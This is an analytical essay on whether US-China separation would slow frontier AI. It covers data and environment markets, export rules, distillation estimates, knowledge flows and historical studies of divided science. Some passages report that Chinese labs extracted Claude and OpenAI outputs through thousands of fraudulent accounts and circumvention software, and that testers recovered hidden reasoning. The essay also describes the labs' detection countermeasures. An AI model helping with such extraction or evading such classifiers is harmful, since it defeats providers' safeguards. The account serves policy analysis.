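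The model generates its own attempts, so developers need good tasks and graders that the model can't fool. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people who build or use environments. Several wanted the model to succeed at least 2% or 3% of the time, because it learns nothing from a task if every attempt gets the same score. One person suggested dropping a task once the success rate reached about 70%. Environments therefore lose value as models improve. Sharing existing environments would advance the frontier once, but a lasting gain would require a steady supply of harder tasks.

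A laboratory can also use compute to make up for some missing data, by having AI models produce synthetic data. This favours the American laboratories that already have the most chips. Developers can have a model rephrase web pages instead of repeating the originals, and companies that sell training data use models to write examples and judge attempts. *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) reports that the chief executive of one such company, Mercor, has said it spends more on running models than on employees.

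### The trade in environments and datasets

Barber and Denain collected typical prices for new environments and tasks. The price of a copy of a website comes from SemiAnalysis, and the others come from their interviewees.

| Item | Price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Copy of a website | about $20,000 |
| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
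| Exclusive rights | four to five times the non-exclusive price |

According to *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector* (Hovde, 2025), leading laboratories each spent roughly $1 billion on data annotation in 2025. By comparison, OpenAI's projected spending on research compute in 2026 was about $19 billion.

American data vendors sell to both American and Chinese laboratories. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* identified at least nine that supply Chinese laboratories, which reportedly buy some of the same products as OpenAI and Anthropic. Some of the contracts are for ready-made datasets that a vendor can sell many times, according to *Isti dobavljači rade za OpenAI i Kinu*, Forbes BiH's account of a Forbes investigation.

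Forbes reported that the six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American vendors. According to the newsletter Roko's Basilisk, this is a rough estimate by two data-labelling entrepreneurs, based on figures from Tencent and ByteDance executives. Figures for individual vendors account for only a small part of it. Mercor got about 2% of its revenue from China in the second quarter of 2026, which would be $20 million a year if its annual revenue was the $1 billion reported in ChinaTalk's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*. AfterQuery reportedly gets half of its $100 million in revenue from Chinese customers. Other vendors would have to earn the remaining $430 million.

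ChinaTalk notes that vendors often sell new datasets and environments more widely, and for far less, some months after their first sale. It gives the hypothetical example of a laboratory that waits and pays a tenth of the original price. But the laboratory would still need compute to train on what it buys. Barber and Denain cite an estimate of $2,400 in compute per task. If the task itself costs $1,000, a 90% discount reduces the total from $3,400 to $2,500, a saving of about a quarter.

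A follower may save more by avoiding bad products. Faulty environments waste compute, and a Chinese laboratory can reduce that risk by buying environments that American laboratories have already found useful. Dagher quotes SemiAnalysis as saying that environments from the vendor Surge "played a huge part" in improving two Chinese models, Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6.

These sales narrow the gap but do little to advance the frontier directly, because the leading laboratories can buy the same products first. They might help indirectly by giving vendors more money to develop new environments. If five American laboratories each spend $1 billion a year on data, Chinese purchases add about a tenth to the total. Ending the sales would cost vendors some income but free their experts to work for American customers, so it could either speed up or slow down progress at the frontier. *Forcing businesses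 to cut ties with China shows US anxiety*, an opinion piece in the Chinese state media outlet Global Times, argues that cutting the trade would make everyone pay more for resources they could have shared.

### Which Chinese laboratories lack data

The newsletter Interconnected, whose author visited most of China's leading laboratories in 2026, distinguishes independent companies from laboratories inside large technology groups. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax are independent and have few data sources of their own, while Alibaba's and ByteDance's laboratories can use data from their parent companies' other businesses. This could explain why Anthropic's February 2026 report on Chinese laboratories that trained on its models' answers named only the three independent companies.

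That evidence has since weakened. ChinaTalk describes a much larger campaign by Alibaba, disclosed in September, that collected 151 million exchanges and targeted software engineering and other long tasks. Large groups also buy from American vendors. ChinaTalk saw data showing that Mercor had sold software-engineering environments to Alibaba. So although the large groups have more records of how people use their products, they still seem to want outside help with expert work.

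Both kinds of laboratory lack good data suppliers at home. One team told Interconnected that it had tried Chinese data vendors and found the quality poor. Dagher cites a co-founder of Z.ai who called China's high-quality data "fragmented and scattered". Interconnected expects the shortage to ease, because a data industry is much easier to build than an advanced chip industry and Chinese laboratories are willing to pay for one.

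### Legal barriers

The main US rule covers personal data. President Biden ordered limits on bulk transfers of this data to China and other "countries of concern" in February 2024, and the Justice Department had written the regulation by April 2025. For instance, data brokers can't sell Americans' location or genetic data in bulk to a Chinese company. But the regulation excludes data that doesn't relate to an individual, so vendors can still sell programming tasks and simulated offices to Chinese companies.

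Dagher wants the government to ban sales of custom training data to listed Chinese developers and make vendors check who their other customers are. He accepts that some data would still reach China, but argues the rule would be practical to enforce because vendors have only a handful of large, well-known customers.

China restricts data exports more broadly. Under laws passed in 2021, companies need a government security assessment before they send "important data" abroad, and must meet separate conditions to transfer personal data. The cyberspace regulator defines important data as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Since July 2026, China's rules on overseas investment have also set requirements for the data that Chinese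 companies export, according to Zhong Lun's *China's Export Control Landscape in the First Half of 2026*.

In October 2026 China proposed banning exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, according to KSAT's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (2026). Companies had to start registering such exports immediately, though the ban was still a draft. The ban would prevent a Chinese company from contributing such a model to a joint project, even if the data stayed in China. It would also give companies that want to sell models abroad a reason to leave sensitive data out of training.

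Beijing may restrict training data more directly. Dagher says the commerce ministry has consulted Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting transfers of their key training data. Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies*, which relays Reuters, reports that the ministry's talks with the same three companies were about access to models.

These rules are not evidence that the frontier has slowed. The US regulation excludes most of the data that laboratories buy for post-training. Dagher argues for a stricter regulation because sales continue, but doesn't identify any model that the present rules have delayed. China's proposed ban is too new to have had much effect.

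Privacy law has delayed access to some data. In June 2024 Meta paused its plan to train on Europeans' public posts after a request from Ireland's data regulator, and it began training on them about 11 months later. But Meta could still train on posts from elsewhere, and the delay doesn't show that any frontier model came out later than it otherwise would have.

### What pooled data would add for the leader

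More Chinese text would probably add little to general ability. The leader can already collect public Chinese web pages, so pooling would mainly add private text. If that increased a supply of 20 trillion tokens by a fifth, loss would fall by 0.004 under the law with DeepMind's constants, and repeating existing text in training could achieve most of that. Text in one language can also partly replace text in another. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* cites a study in which good text in a second language partly made up for a shortage in the first. Private Chinese text might help more with tasks that depend on local knowledge, such as handling Chinese legal or medical records.

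Industrial data is a stronger candidate. Interconnected argues that China has an advantage in manufacturing and supply chain data, but not in the general knowledge that frontier models need. Factory records could help models diagnose faulty machines or plan production, and robots need recordings of physical movement that web pages can't replace. Interconnected doesn't estimate the gain. To measure it, a laboratory could train the same model with and without the Chinese records and test both versions in factories elsewhere. Even a large gain might barely change a score like the ECI, because most of the benchmarks behind it test knowledge, mathematics and programming.

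Sharing user feedback would add requests from people who use ByteDance's Doubao or Alibaba's Qwen instead of ChatGPT, and these could reveal errors that American users rarely notice. But OpenAI already has hundreds of millions of users, and many of the new requests would resemble the ones it gets now. Outsiders can't easily judge how much user conversations improve a model, because companies keep both the conversations and the training results private.

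The leader has little need for a Chinese partner when buying data. Chinese laboratories spend an estimated $500 million with American vendors, and OpenAI could match that with less than 3% of its projected research compute budget. Barber and Denain's interviewees said that the main bottleneck was maintaining quality while producing more tasks, and that experts were easier to find than people who could manage them and check their work. Chinese specialists could help, but only if the project also found enough people to supervise them.

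## Knowledge that crosses the border, and which direction matters

When a Chinese laboratory learns something from an American model, the gap between the two countries narrows, but the world's best model doesn't arrive any sooner, because the leader already had that knowledge. Knowledge that crosses the border directly speeds up frontier progress only when it reaches the leader, as when Chinese researchers publish a method American laboratories haven't found or go to work for one of those laboratories.

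A simple formula describes the leader's side:

**leader's improvements per year = a + n × b**

If the leader finds 100 improvements a year itself and Chinese laboratories publish 40, a quarter of which are new to the leader, the leader gains 110 a year. If Chinese laboratories also copy 60 of the leader's improvements, they move much closer to the frontier, but the leader still gains 110.

Copying can affect the frontier indirectly. Chinese researchers who don't have to rediscover American methods have more time to look for new ones, which would raise b. But if they spend that time reproducing American work, less of what they publish will be new to Americans, which would lower n. Copying might also bring a follower close enough to overtake the leader with an idea of its own. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that some experts doubt this and compare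 Chinese laboratories to a water-skier, who can briefly go faster than the boat but never overtakes it.

### The channels

| Channel | What it carries | How soon the recipient can use it | Who gains most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | Methods, and evidence that they work | After months of testing and training | Laboratories in both countries |
| Open-weight models | A finished model and its design | Within days | Developers without a frontier model |
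| Distillation | Skills that a stronger model already has | After a further round of training | The follower |
| Staff who move | Experience, including of what failed | Within weeks | Mostly the leader, which pays more |
| Theft of parameters | The whole model | Almost at once | The thief |

Even a short announcement can help a follower, because it shows that a goal is achievable. Anson Ho's April 2026 analysis for Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months, with limited public information. Several labs built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, o1. DeepSeek's R1 may have taken a tenth of o1's training compute, though Epoch AI calls its figure for o1 a speculative guess.

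Matching an existing level of capability takes far less compute each year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, compared models' training compute with their benchmark scores and found that the compute needed to match a given score falls by a factor of 16 to 60 a year, depending on how one averages the data. If a follower has a sixteenth of the leader's compute, and its compute grows fivefold a year, it would match the leader's present model in 7.6 months at the lower rate (12 × ln(16) / ln(16 × 5)) and in 5.8 months at the higher rate.

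Those results are close to the lag that evaluators have measured for Chinese models. But the rates come from the performance of actual models, so they combine the effects of everything that reduces the resources a follower needs, including distillation, and can't be used to estimate how much any one channel contributes.

People carry knowledge that papers usually leave out, such as which promising ideas failed. People move in both directions, but the leaders pay more. Ho estimates that junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The American salaries are still about twice as high after adjusting for the cost of living.

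Stealing the leader's model would narrow the gap between rivals fastest. The Institute for Progress (IFP) warns that AI companies can't currently stop a well-resourced state from stealing a model's parameters. The thief would get the model without training it, but would still need chips to run it. The leader would keep its own copy, so the frontier would stay where it was until someone built a better model.

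Buildings and equipment are a small part of the burden of guarding against theft. IFP cites a RAND estimate of $277 million to $345 million for a large, highly secure data centre, less than 2% of OpenAI's projected spending on research compute in 2026. Security rules might slow research more than the expense would, if researchers could no longer freely use the model or discuss it with colleagues.

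### What distillation transfers

In distillation, developers train one model, the student, on answers from another, the teacher. The method is more than a decade old. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) cites a 2015 paper on it by Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean.

Training the student model takes less work because the teacher model's answers show the results of expensive trial and error. In one experiment that Hindustan Times describes, DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its strongest model. The small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%.

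Much distillation is ordinary engineering. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, gives the example of Black Forest Labs, which distilled its best image generator into smaller versions. The White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of making open models, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. CNAS defines "adversarial distillation" as extracting a model's abilities at scale, without authorisation, for a foreign adversary or a company under its jurisdiction.

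DeepSeek's own experiments show how much of a large model's ability distillation can transfer to a smaller one. DeepSeek distilled R1, which uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token, into smaller models from Alibaba. The AIME and MATH benchmarks test mathematics, and GPQA consists of difficult science questions.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
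| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter student nearly matched R1 on MATH but fell more than 20 points short on the other two tests. Smaller students lose more of the teacher's performance, so a shortage of chips also limits what a laboratory can gain from distillation. IFP uses this point to argue for export controls. IAPS, another policy institute, adds in *AI Distillation Attacks*, citing Anthropic, that distillation at scale itself takes substantial compute.

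Copying another model's answers doesn't replace the rest of training. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026) argues that distilled data mostly gives a model a starting point and the big gains come from the reinforcement learning that follows. Beren's laboratory, Zyphra, also distils, preferring it to hiring human experts because it costs far less. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, who studies open models, describes most distillation as using a model to clean and refine existing data. He thinks it can still help a laboratory catch up much faster.

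### Whether following can make up for a tenfold shortage of compute

Ho considered three ways for a laboratory with a tenth of the leader's compute to keep up. It could find better methods than the leader, copy the leader's methods, or train on the outputs of the leader's models. Each narrows the gap only if it helps the smaller laboratory more than the leader. If both become three times as efficient, the tenfold difference remains.

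Of the three, only finding better methods lets a follower overtake the leader. Laboratories short of chips have a strong reason to try risky ideas that could save compute, while a failed idea wastes much more of a leader's compute because its training runs are larger. But the leader can run more experiments and pay for better researchers. Ho notes that the Transformer (the design behind modern language models), the scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI. He sees no reason to expect smaller laboratories to innovate much faster, and thinks they are more likely to be slower.

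Copying methods saves some research, but a follower still has to work out the missing details and run the training. If the run takes three months, as in Ho's example, the leader keeps advancing in the meantime. MiniMax and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still used much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, so copying hasn't removed their need for research. Leaders can copy followers too, especially when a follower publishes its models.

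Ho found the strongest case for training on a better model's outputs, though his evidence varies widely:

- **R1's students.** Distillation saved several times the pre-training compute needed for a given GPQA score, and hundreds of times or more for a given MATH score.
- **Olmo 3.** The American non-profit Allen Institute for AI beat the best open models of similar size with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one part of its process, so six is an upper bound on what distillation saved.
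- **OpenAI's mini models.** They plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from. People preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, but the mini models do worse on some other tests.

The three examples measure different things, and Ho says it isn't clear how to convert them into compute. He concludes that distillation might reduce the compute needed several-fold, but probably not tenfold. A follower would therefore narrow the gap but stay behind.

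### The Institute for Progress's estimate

The Institute for Progress produced the best-known estimate of how many months distillation takes off the American lead. According to ChinaTalk, the institute estimates that a sixteenfold advantage in compute should put American laboratories 13 months ahead, and that distillation reduces that lead by about 6.5 months. The institute's evidence included DeepSeek's experiments with R1.

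On the logarithmic scale used earlier, that equals a fourfold saving in compute. The same scale shows how the result would change if distillation saved more or less:

**months recovered = 13 × ln(saving in compute) / ln(16)**

| Saving in compute | Months recovered | Lead that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 5.2 | 7.8 |
| 4 times | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 6 times | 8.4 | 4.6 |
| 10 times | 10.8 | 2.2 |

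A fourfold saving fits Ho's "several-fold", and the lead that remains is close to the measured one. But Ho and the institute both relied on DeepSeek's experiments, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

Those experiments are also a poor match for what Chinese laboratories do with American models. DeepSeek owned the teacher model and had its full reasoning, while Claude's users see much less of Claude's reasoning. The experiments may understate the gain from distillation because their student models were small. The largest Chinese models have trillions of parameters, and a larger student can learn more. But the experiments may also overstate the gain, because they focused on mathematics and science questions with known answers, where distillation seems to work best.

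The match with the measured lead depends on how one dates the models. ChinaTalk adds two months to Epoch AI's seven because American companies hold back their best models for longer than Chinese companies do. If the true lead is nine months, a starting point of 13 months leaves only four for distillation and everything else China learns from the United States. Those four months would be worth about 2.3 times the compute. ChinaTalk, however, suspects that what China learns is worth somewhat more than 6.5 months in total, counting cheaper datasets, stolen secrets and news of successful methods.

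IFP's own 2026 policy report uses different figures. It credits export controls with a tenfold advantage in compute and a lead of about eight months, and says that countering distillation could add another seven months, "per a US industry estimate". For a tenfold advantage to produce the resulting 15-month lead, effective compute would have to grow only about sixfold a year, compared with 13-fold in the calculation that ChinaTalk reports. At that slower rate, seven months corresponds to about three times the compute. So the two sets of figures roughly agree on how much distillation helps in terms of compute, but not on how many months of lead a given compute advantage produces.

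Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington gives a slightly lower estimate. Hindustan Times puts the gap at three to six months and quotes his view that it could almost double without distillation, which would mean distillation shortens it by a little under three to six months. These estimates all measure how far behind China would be, and don't imply that American models would arrive sooner if distillation stopped.

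### What the laboratories claim, and the Chinese response

Most figures on the scale of distillation come from American companies that lose customers to cheaper Chinese models. Anthropic, one of these companies, also campaigns for tighter chip controls and measures to disrupt distillation. Outsiders can't check its figures because only Anthropic has the account records.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of exchanging more than 16 million messages with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax exchanged about 13 million of them, mostly on programming tasks. In September Anthropic reported that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages in five months. Alibaba accounted for 151 million, over about three months according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*.

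OpenAI has made similar accusations. It told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had written software to collect outputs from OpenAI's models and had got around its access restrictions, according to Just Security, a law and policy website.

It is hard to tell from message counts how much a model improved. Ho estimates that MiniMax might have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude, which would be plenty if the data were good, since distilling R1 took only about four billion. But after reading Anthropic's descriptions of how the three companies used Claude, Lambert called the likely impact "very mixed".

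The dispute became more political after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. Kratsios accused the company of distilling the model from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and of using restricted Nvidia chips. *Being second best in the AGI race just got way cheaper*, a post by the blogger ignacyr, reports that he gave no public proof. It also reports Moonshot's reply that the two releases were only 37 days apart, too little time to train a state-of-the-art model. That is a good argument against Moonshot having built K3 on Fable 5 from the start, but the company could still have added Fable 5's answers late in training or used answers from earlier Claude models.

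Beijing called the accusations baseless and the threat of sanctions "technological bullying", according to the German broadcaster DW. Giulia Neaher, an analyst at the Stimson Center in Washington, told DW that much of K3's success came from the talent, infrastructure and resources behind it. La Nouvelle Tribune's *États-Unis ou Chine* (2026) reports that Beijing also accused American companies of copying Chinese models. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, told staff in July that the company would not distil other companies' models. He reportedly accepted that this was making ByteDance fall behind, but thought a company relying on distillation would struggle to overtake the leaders.

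Sources also disagree about how good distilled models are. A White House memorandum from April 2026 stated that they "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Lebovic (2026) replied in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this no longer always holds, citing the cybersecurity skills of Z.ai's GLM-5.1. If a distilled model does outperform the original in some field, its developer must have added something that the leader could learn from.

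### The countermeasures of autumn 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and use automatic classifiers to look for large-scale extraction. Anthropic also charges for requests that Claude refuses, which makes failed attempts expensive. Fudan University cites a Bloomberg report from early April that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information about distillation through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum.

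Anthropic says early evidence suggests its measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. OpenAI says its own testers used to recover hidden reasoning in 54% of attempts and now succeed in under 1%. Both companies are reporting early figures on their own defences, and Anthropic expects attackers to adapt.

The difference between a 90% cut and a 99% cut is important. If MiniMax had obtained 100 billion tokens, a 90% cut would leave it with ten billion, more than twice what it took to distil R1, while a 99% cut would leave one billion, a quarter of what it took. Hiding the reasoning also makes the remaining data less useful, though ChinaTalk thinks this protects programming less than mathematics. Customers still receive the code a model writes, and other developers can test whether it works.

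The measures could slightly slow frontier AI. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic might give up 5% to 7% of its revenue. If its compute fell by the same percentage, the earlier conversion formula would give a delay of seven to ten days. The real delay should be shorter, because Anthropic could move the chips that served the lost customers to research.

### What flows back to American developers

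DeepSeek's best-known methods illustrate what Chinese research can offer the leader. Ho names two, multi-head latent attention (MLA) and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO).

MLA saves memory by compressing the information a language model stores about every earlier token and working from the compressed version. The model refers back to this information as it writes, and in long conversations it takes up much of a chip's memory. If it shrank to a tenth of its size, the same memory could hold ten times as many conversations. A company could then serve its users with fewer chips and move the rest to research.

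GRPO makes reinforcement learning cheaper. An older method trains a second network to predict how well the model should do, and then rewards attempts that beat the prediction. GRPO drops the second network. It has the model attempt the same task several times and compares each attempt with the group:

**advantage of an attempt = (its score − the group's average) / the group's standard deviation**

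If two of eight attempts score 1 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each success gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58, so training reinforces what the successful attempts did. The developer no longer has to train the second network, which is often as large as the model itself, but still has to generate all the attempts.

The Allen Institute for AI used a version of GRPO to train Olmo 3. DeepSeek published both methods, so leading American companies can use them, but those companies don't describe their training in enough detail to show whether they do. Even a modest saving would be useful to them. If effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, as assumed earlier, a method that made the leader 10% more efficient would bring the frontier forward by about 13 days, and one that made it 25% more efficient would bring it forward by about a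 month.

Finished Chinese models spread more visibly, mostly among American companies that aren't at the frontier. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that Cursor, a programming-software company, built a coding model on a Chinese open-weight model, which made it much cheaper than what OpenAI and Anthropic offer. La Nouvelle Tribune reports that several other American start-ups build on Chinese models because they are cheap and open. It also cites a Lawfare figure that Chinese open-weight models account for about 61% of use among the most popular models on OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to different models. That share was under 2% in late 2024. Ho warns that OpenRouter is a misleading guide to the whole market because, for example, most Claude users probably don't go through it.

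Some of this knowledge may have started in the United States. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, by Sequoia Capital, a venture-capital firm that invests in AI, describes how Chinese laboratories allegedly extract skills from American models and publish open-weight models, which Western developers then lawfully use for post-training. American companies' terms forbid rivals to train directly on their models' outputs. Smaller American developers could therefore get American knowledge through China, while the leader would get back only knowledge it already had.

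Chinese companies learn from each other's open models in the same way. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* reports unverified claims from people in the industry that Moonshot based Kimi 2.5 on DeepSeek V3 and that Z.ai based GLM-5 on V3.2. One person said that months of in-house experiments could still produce a worse result than waiting for DeepSeek's next release. This reuse avoids duplicated work but may leave fewer laboratories trying different approaches.

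Chinese models sometimes lead on particular tasks. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that when Moonshot released Kimi K3, it beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's test of front-end coding (building the parts of websites that users see). American laboratories can study open-weight models like K3, but the releases don't include the training data or all the methods used to build them.

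### What the leader would lose under complete separation

If nothing crossed the border, American laboratories would have to find for themselves the methods they now take from China. The cost depends on x, the share of the leader's yearly progress in methods that comes from Chinese ideas, and r, the number of months it would take the leader to find those ideas alone. At any time it would lack the last r months of Chinese contributions. If methods become three times as efficient each year and effective compute grows fifteenfold,

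**delay in months = x × r × ln(3) / ln(15) ≈ 0.41 × x × r**

| Share of progress from Chinese ideas | Found alone after 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 days | 7 days | 15 days |
| 10% | 7 days | 15 days | 30 days |
| 20% | 15 days | 30 days | 59 days |

This is a level effect, since the delay stays the same as long as x and r do. The share x is a guess because American companies are secretive, but ChinaTalk says American innovations far outnumber Chinese ones, which suggests it is low. Rediscovery may also be quick for ideas that many people are close to finding, though a leader with plenty of chips might take longer to find ways to use fewer.

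The research equation used earlier gives a similar result. It put an American project with all of China's researchers and chips 1.7 months ahead of one that received no Chinese ideas. If published work now brings American laboratories half to three-quarters of that extra research effort, losing that work would delay them by about four to six weeks.

A single company could lose more than these figures suggest if it were cut off from Chinese research. OpenAI can read DeepSeek's papers but not Anthropic's internal notes, so Chinese work may make up a large part of what it learns from other laboratories. It could recover some of the loss by exchanging more research with American rivals.

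Complete separation would also stop Chinese researchers from moving to American laboratories. With the exponents used earlier, a research force 10% smaller than it would otherwise be delays the frontier by about a week, and one 30% smaller delays it by a little over three weeks. These estimates treat all researchers as equally productive. The delay would be longer if the missing researchers were among the very best, and it would grow over several years as laboratories missed each new group of graduates.

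China would lose much more than the United States. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese laboratories would be 13 to 14 months behind American ones if they couldn't follow them, instead of six or seven. That would set China back about seven months, compared with a few days to two months for the leader's methods. Chinese laboratories that could no longer copy might eventually follow ByteDance's example and do more original work, but under complete separation none of it would reach American researchers.

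## Evidence from earlier divisions of science

The estimates of what American laboratories would lose under complete separation rest on guesses about how much of their progress comes from Chinese ideas and how long they would take to find those ideas alone. History shows what happened to other scientists when a border closed or opened, but it can't supply either number for AI. The best studies compare scientists who depended on colleagues across the border with similar scientists who didn't, which helps separate the effect of the division from other changes at the time.

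### The First World War

Between 1900 and 1914, scientists held about 30 large international congresses a year and received each other's journals within weeks. World War I then split them into an Allied camp, which included Britain, France and later the United States, and a Central camp led by Germany. Only seven such congresses took place from 1915 to 1918. After the war, Allied scientists kept Germans and their former partners out of most international meetings, in a boycott that officially lasted until June 1926.

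*Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) used entry stamps from Harvard's library to measure how long after publication journals arrived. A German journal of analytical chemistry took 26 days before the First World War, about 500 days in 1917, and still about 100 days in the early 1920s. The delay for the British journal *Nature* rose only from 10 days to 27 during the war.

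Scientists soon cited far fewer recent papers from the enemy camp. The share of references to these papers fell by about 85% relative to research from home. Most scientists probably hadn't seen them. If hostility had been the reason, citations to the enemy's prewar papers should have fallen too, and they didn't.

Iaria and colleagues tested whether this hurt scientists' own research by following 8,734 scientists who held university posts by 1914, using their papers in 160 leading journals from 1905 to 1930. They compared fields that had relied on top research from the other camp with those that had relied on top research from home. For example, 32% of American biochemists' references to top research had been to work from the other camp, mostly from Germany. For American biologists the figure was 6%.

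After 1914, the biochemists published 33% fewer papers a year than if they had kept pace with the biologists. Italian physicists, who had relied on research from the other camp more than almost anyone, published 55% fewer than scientists who had used only top research from their own countries.

The best foreign work mattered most. Scientists who had relied on the most-cited 1% of papers lost about twice as much output as those who had relied on the top 3%. Their chance of writing a paper that led to a Nobel Prize nomination fell by an amount about equal to its prewar level, though the sample has only 234 nominees. They also introduced fewer new scientific terms that later appeared in American patents.

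The war disrupted research in other ways, but the result held when Iaria and colleagues left out chemists, many of whom had worked on weapons, and when they adjusted for deaths and fighting in each country. It also held within the United States, where no battles took place.

The affected scientists still hadn't caught up by 1930, four years after the boycott ended. This fits poorly with the research equation used earlier, in which such a slowdown gradually fades. But the study followed only people who already had posts in 1914, so it can't show whether younger scientists recovered sooner.

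A loss of papers also doesn't necessarily delay the most important discoveries. Werner Heisenberg published his version of quantum mechanics in Germany in 1925, while the boycott was still in force. German physicists had kept their links with neutral countries. In 1922 Niels Bohr came from Denmark to lecture in Göttingen on his latest theories of the atom, and Heisenberg attended. Nobody can know whether quantum mechanics would have arrived sooner without the boycott.

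### American and Chinese scientists since 2018

In 2018 the US Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that ran until 2022. Also in 2018, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most federal medical research, began asking universities to investigate scientists who might have concealed foreign funding. By July 2021 the disclosed NIH cases involved 214 scientists, about 90% of whom were investigated over links with China. Many other scientists became wary of working with Chinese partners.

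Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, compared 35,140 American life scientists who had published with Chinese colleagues between 2010 and 2014 to 78,086 whose foreign co-authors all came from other countries. Relative to the second group, the first group's output of biomedical papers fell by only about 2% after 2018, but citations to their papers fell by about 10%.

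Jia and colleagues couldn't tell whether the papers were worse or whether other scientists had become reluctant to cite them. The pandemic may also have affected the two groups differently, but the gap opened in 2019, before it began, and was wider in fields with more US–China collaboration.

They also interviewed 12 scientists, several of whom had lost access to laboratories, machines and graduate students in China. Two said they had done their best research with Chinese colleagues and worried that their future work would matter less.

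*Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared two groups of American scientists across the natural sciences, engineering and mathematics: 6,926 who had written at least three papers with Chinese colleagues, and 13,685 similar scientists with other foreign partners. Those with Chinese co-authors received 17.5% less federal funding a year. By the end of 2021, 92% of them were still publishing, compared with 95% of the others. The departures were concentrated in fields such as engineering, computing, mathematics and physics.

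Many of those who stayed moved to new topics. Switching protected their funding in less sensitive fields, but not in areas such as nanotechnology and digital hardware. Scientists who change topics also tend to attract fewer citations.

The funding gap probably overstates the loss to American science as a whole. When one scientist loses a grant, the agency can give the money to another, who may well be in the comparison group. If the second scientist does equally good work, there will be a large gap between the groups even though total output hasn't changed.

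In *Scientific Isolation?*, Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2025) compared Chinese researchers who had often worked with Americans but never with Europeans to those who had often worked with Europeans but never with Americans. Relative to the second group, the first group's yearly citations fell by 6% after 2018 and its papers in top journals fell by about 9%. The losses were largest for the best researchers and for those in fields dominated by Americans. The first group's new co-authors were also weaker on average, so they hadn't fully replaced the Americans.

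| Study | Scientists affected | Compared with | Relative change after 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | US life scientists with Chinese co-authors | Those with other foreign co-authors | 2% fewer papers, 10% fewer citations |
| Li and colleagues | US scientists with at least three such papers | Similar scientists with other foreign co-authors | 17.5% less federal funding |
| Aghion and colleagues | Chinese researchers with US co-authors | Those with European co-authors | 9% fewer top-journal papers, 6% fewer citations |

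Aghion and colleagues also roughly estimated that researchers across China, who published about 60,000 papers in top journals in 2021, would have published about 72,000 without the restrictions. That is a larger percentage loss than the 9% among the researchers in the study, which is odd because many Chinese researchers never worked with Americans. The estimate applies the study's results to the whole fall in joint papers after 2018, some of which may be due to the pandemic. The same method gives a loss of only about 4% in China's total number of papers. China's output in top journals also kept rising, so this looks more like a level effect than a rate effect.

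Other researchers have found less damage. Aghion and colleagues note that Li and Wang (2024) used a similar design and found a considerably smaller effect on Chinese scientists. They also report that Flynn and colleagues (2024) found similar trends in output after 2018 among Chinese authors who cited American work and those who cited British work.

Flynn and colleagues also found that Chinese authors cited American work less after 2018, but American authors didn't cite Chinese work any less. The second result matters more for the pace of frontier AI, because it suggests that American scientists were still using published Chinese research. The same study found that fewer Chinese students enrolled in American doctoral programmes, which would reduce the supply of researchers in later years.

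None of these studies directly measures total progress, but Jia and colleagues came closest by comparing how fast each field grew in the United States and China with its growth in 48 other countries. In fields where the affected scientists' citation losses were 10 percentage points larger, American output grew about 3% less and Chinese output about 5% less. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that both countries lost some research and China lost more.

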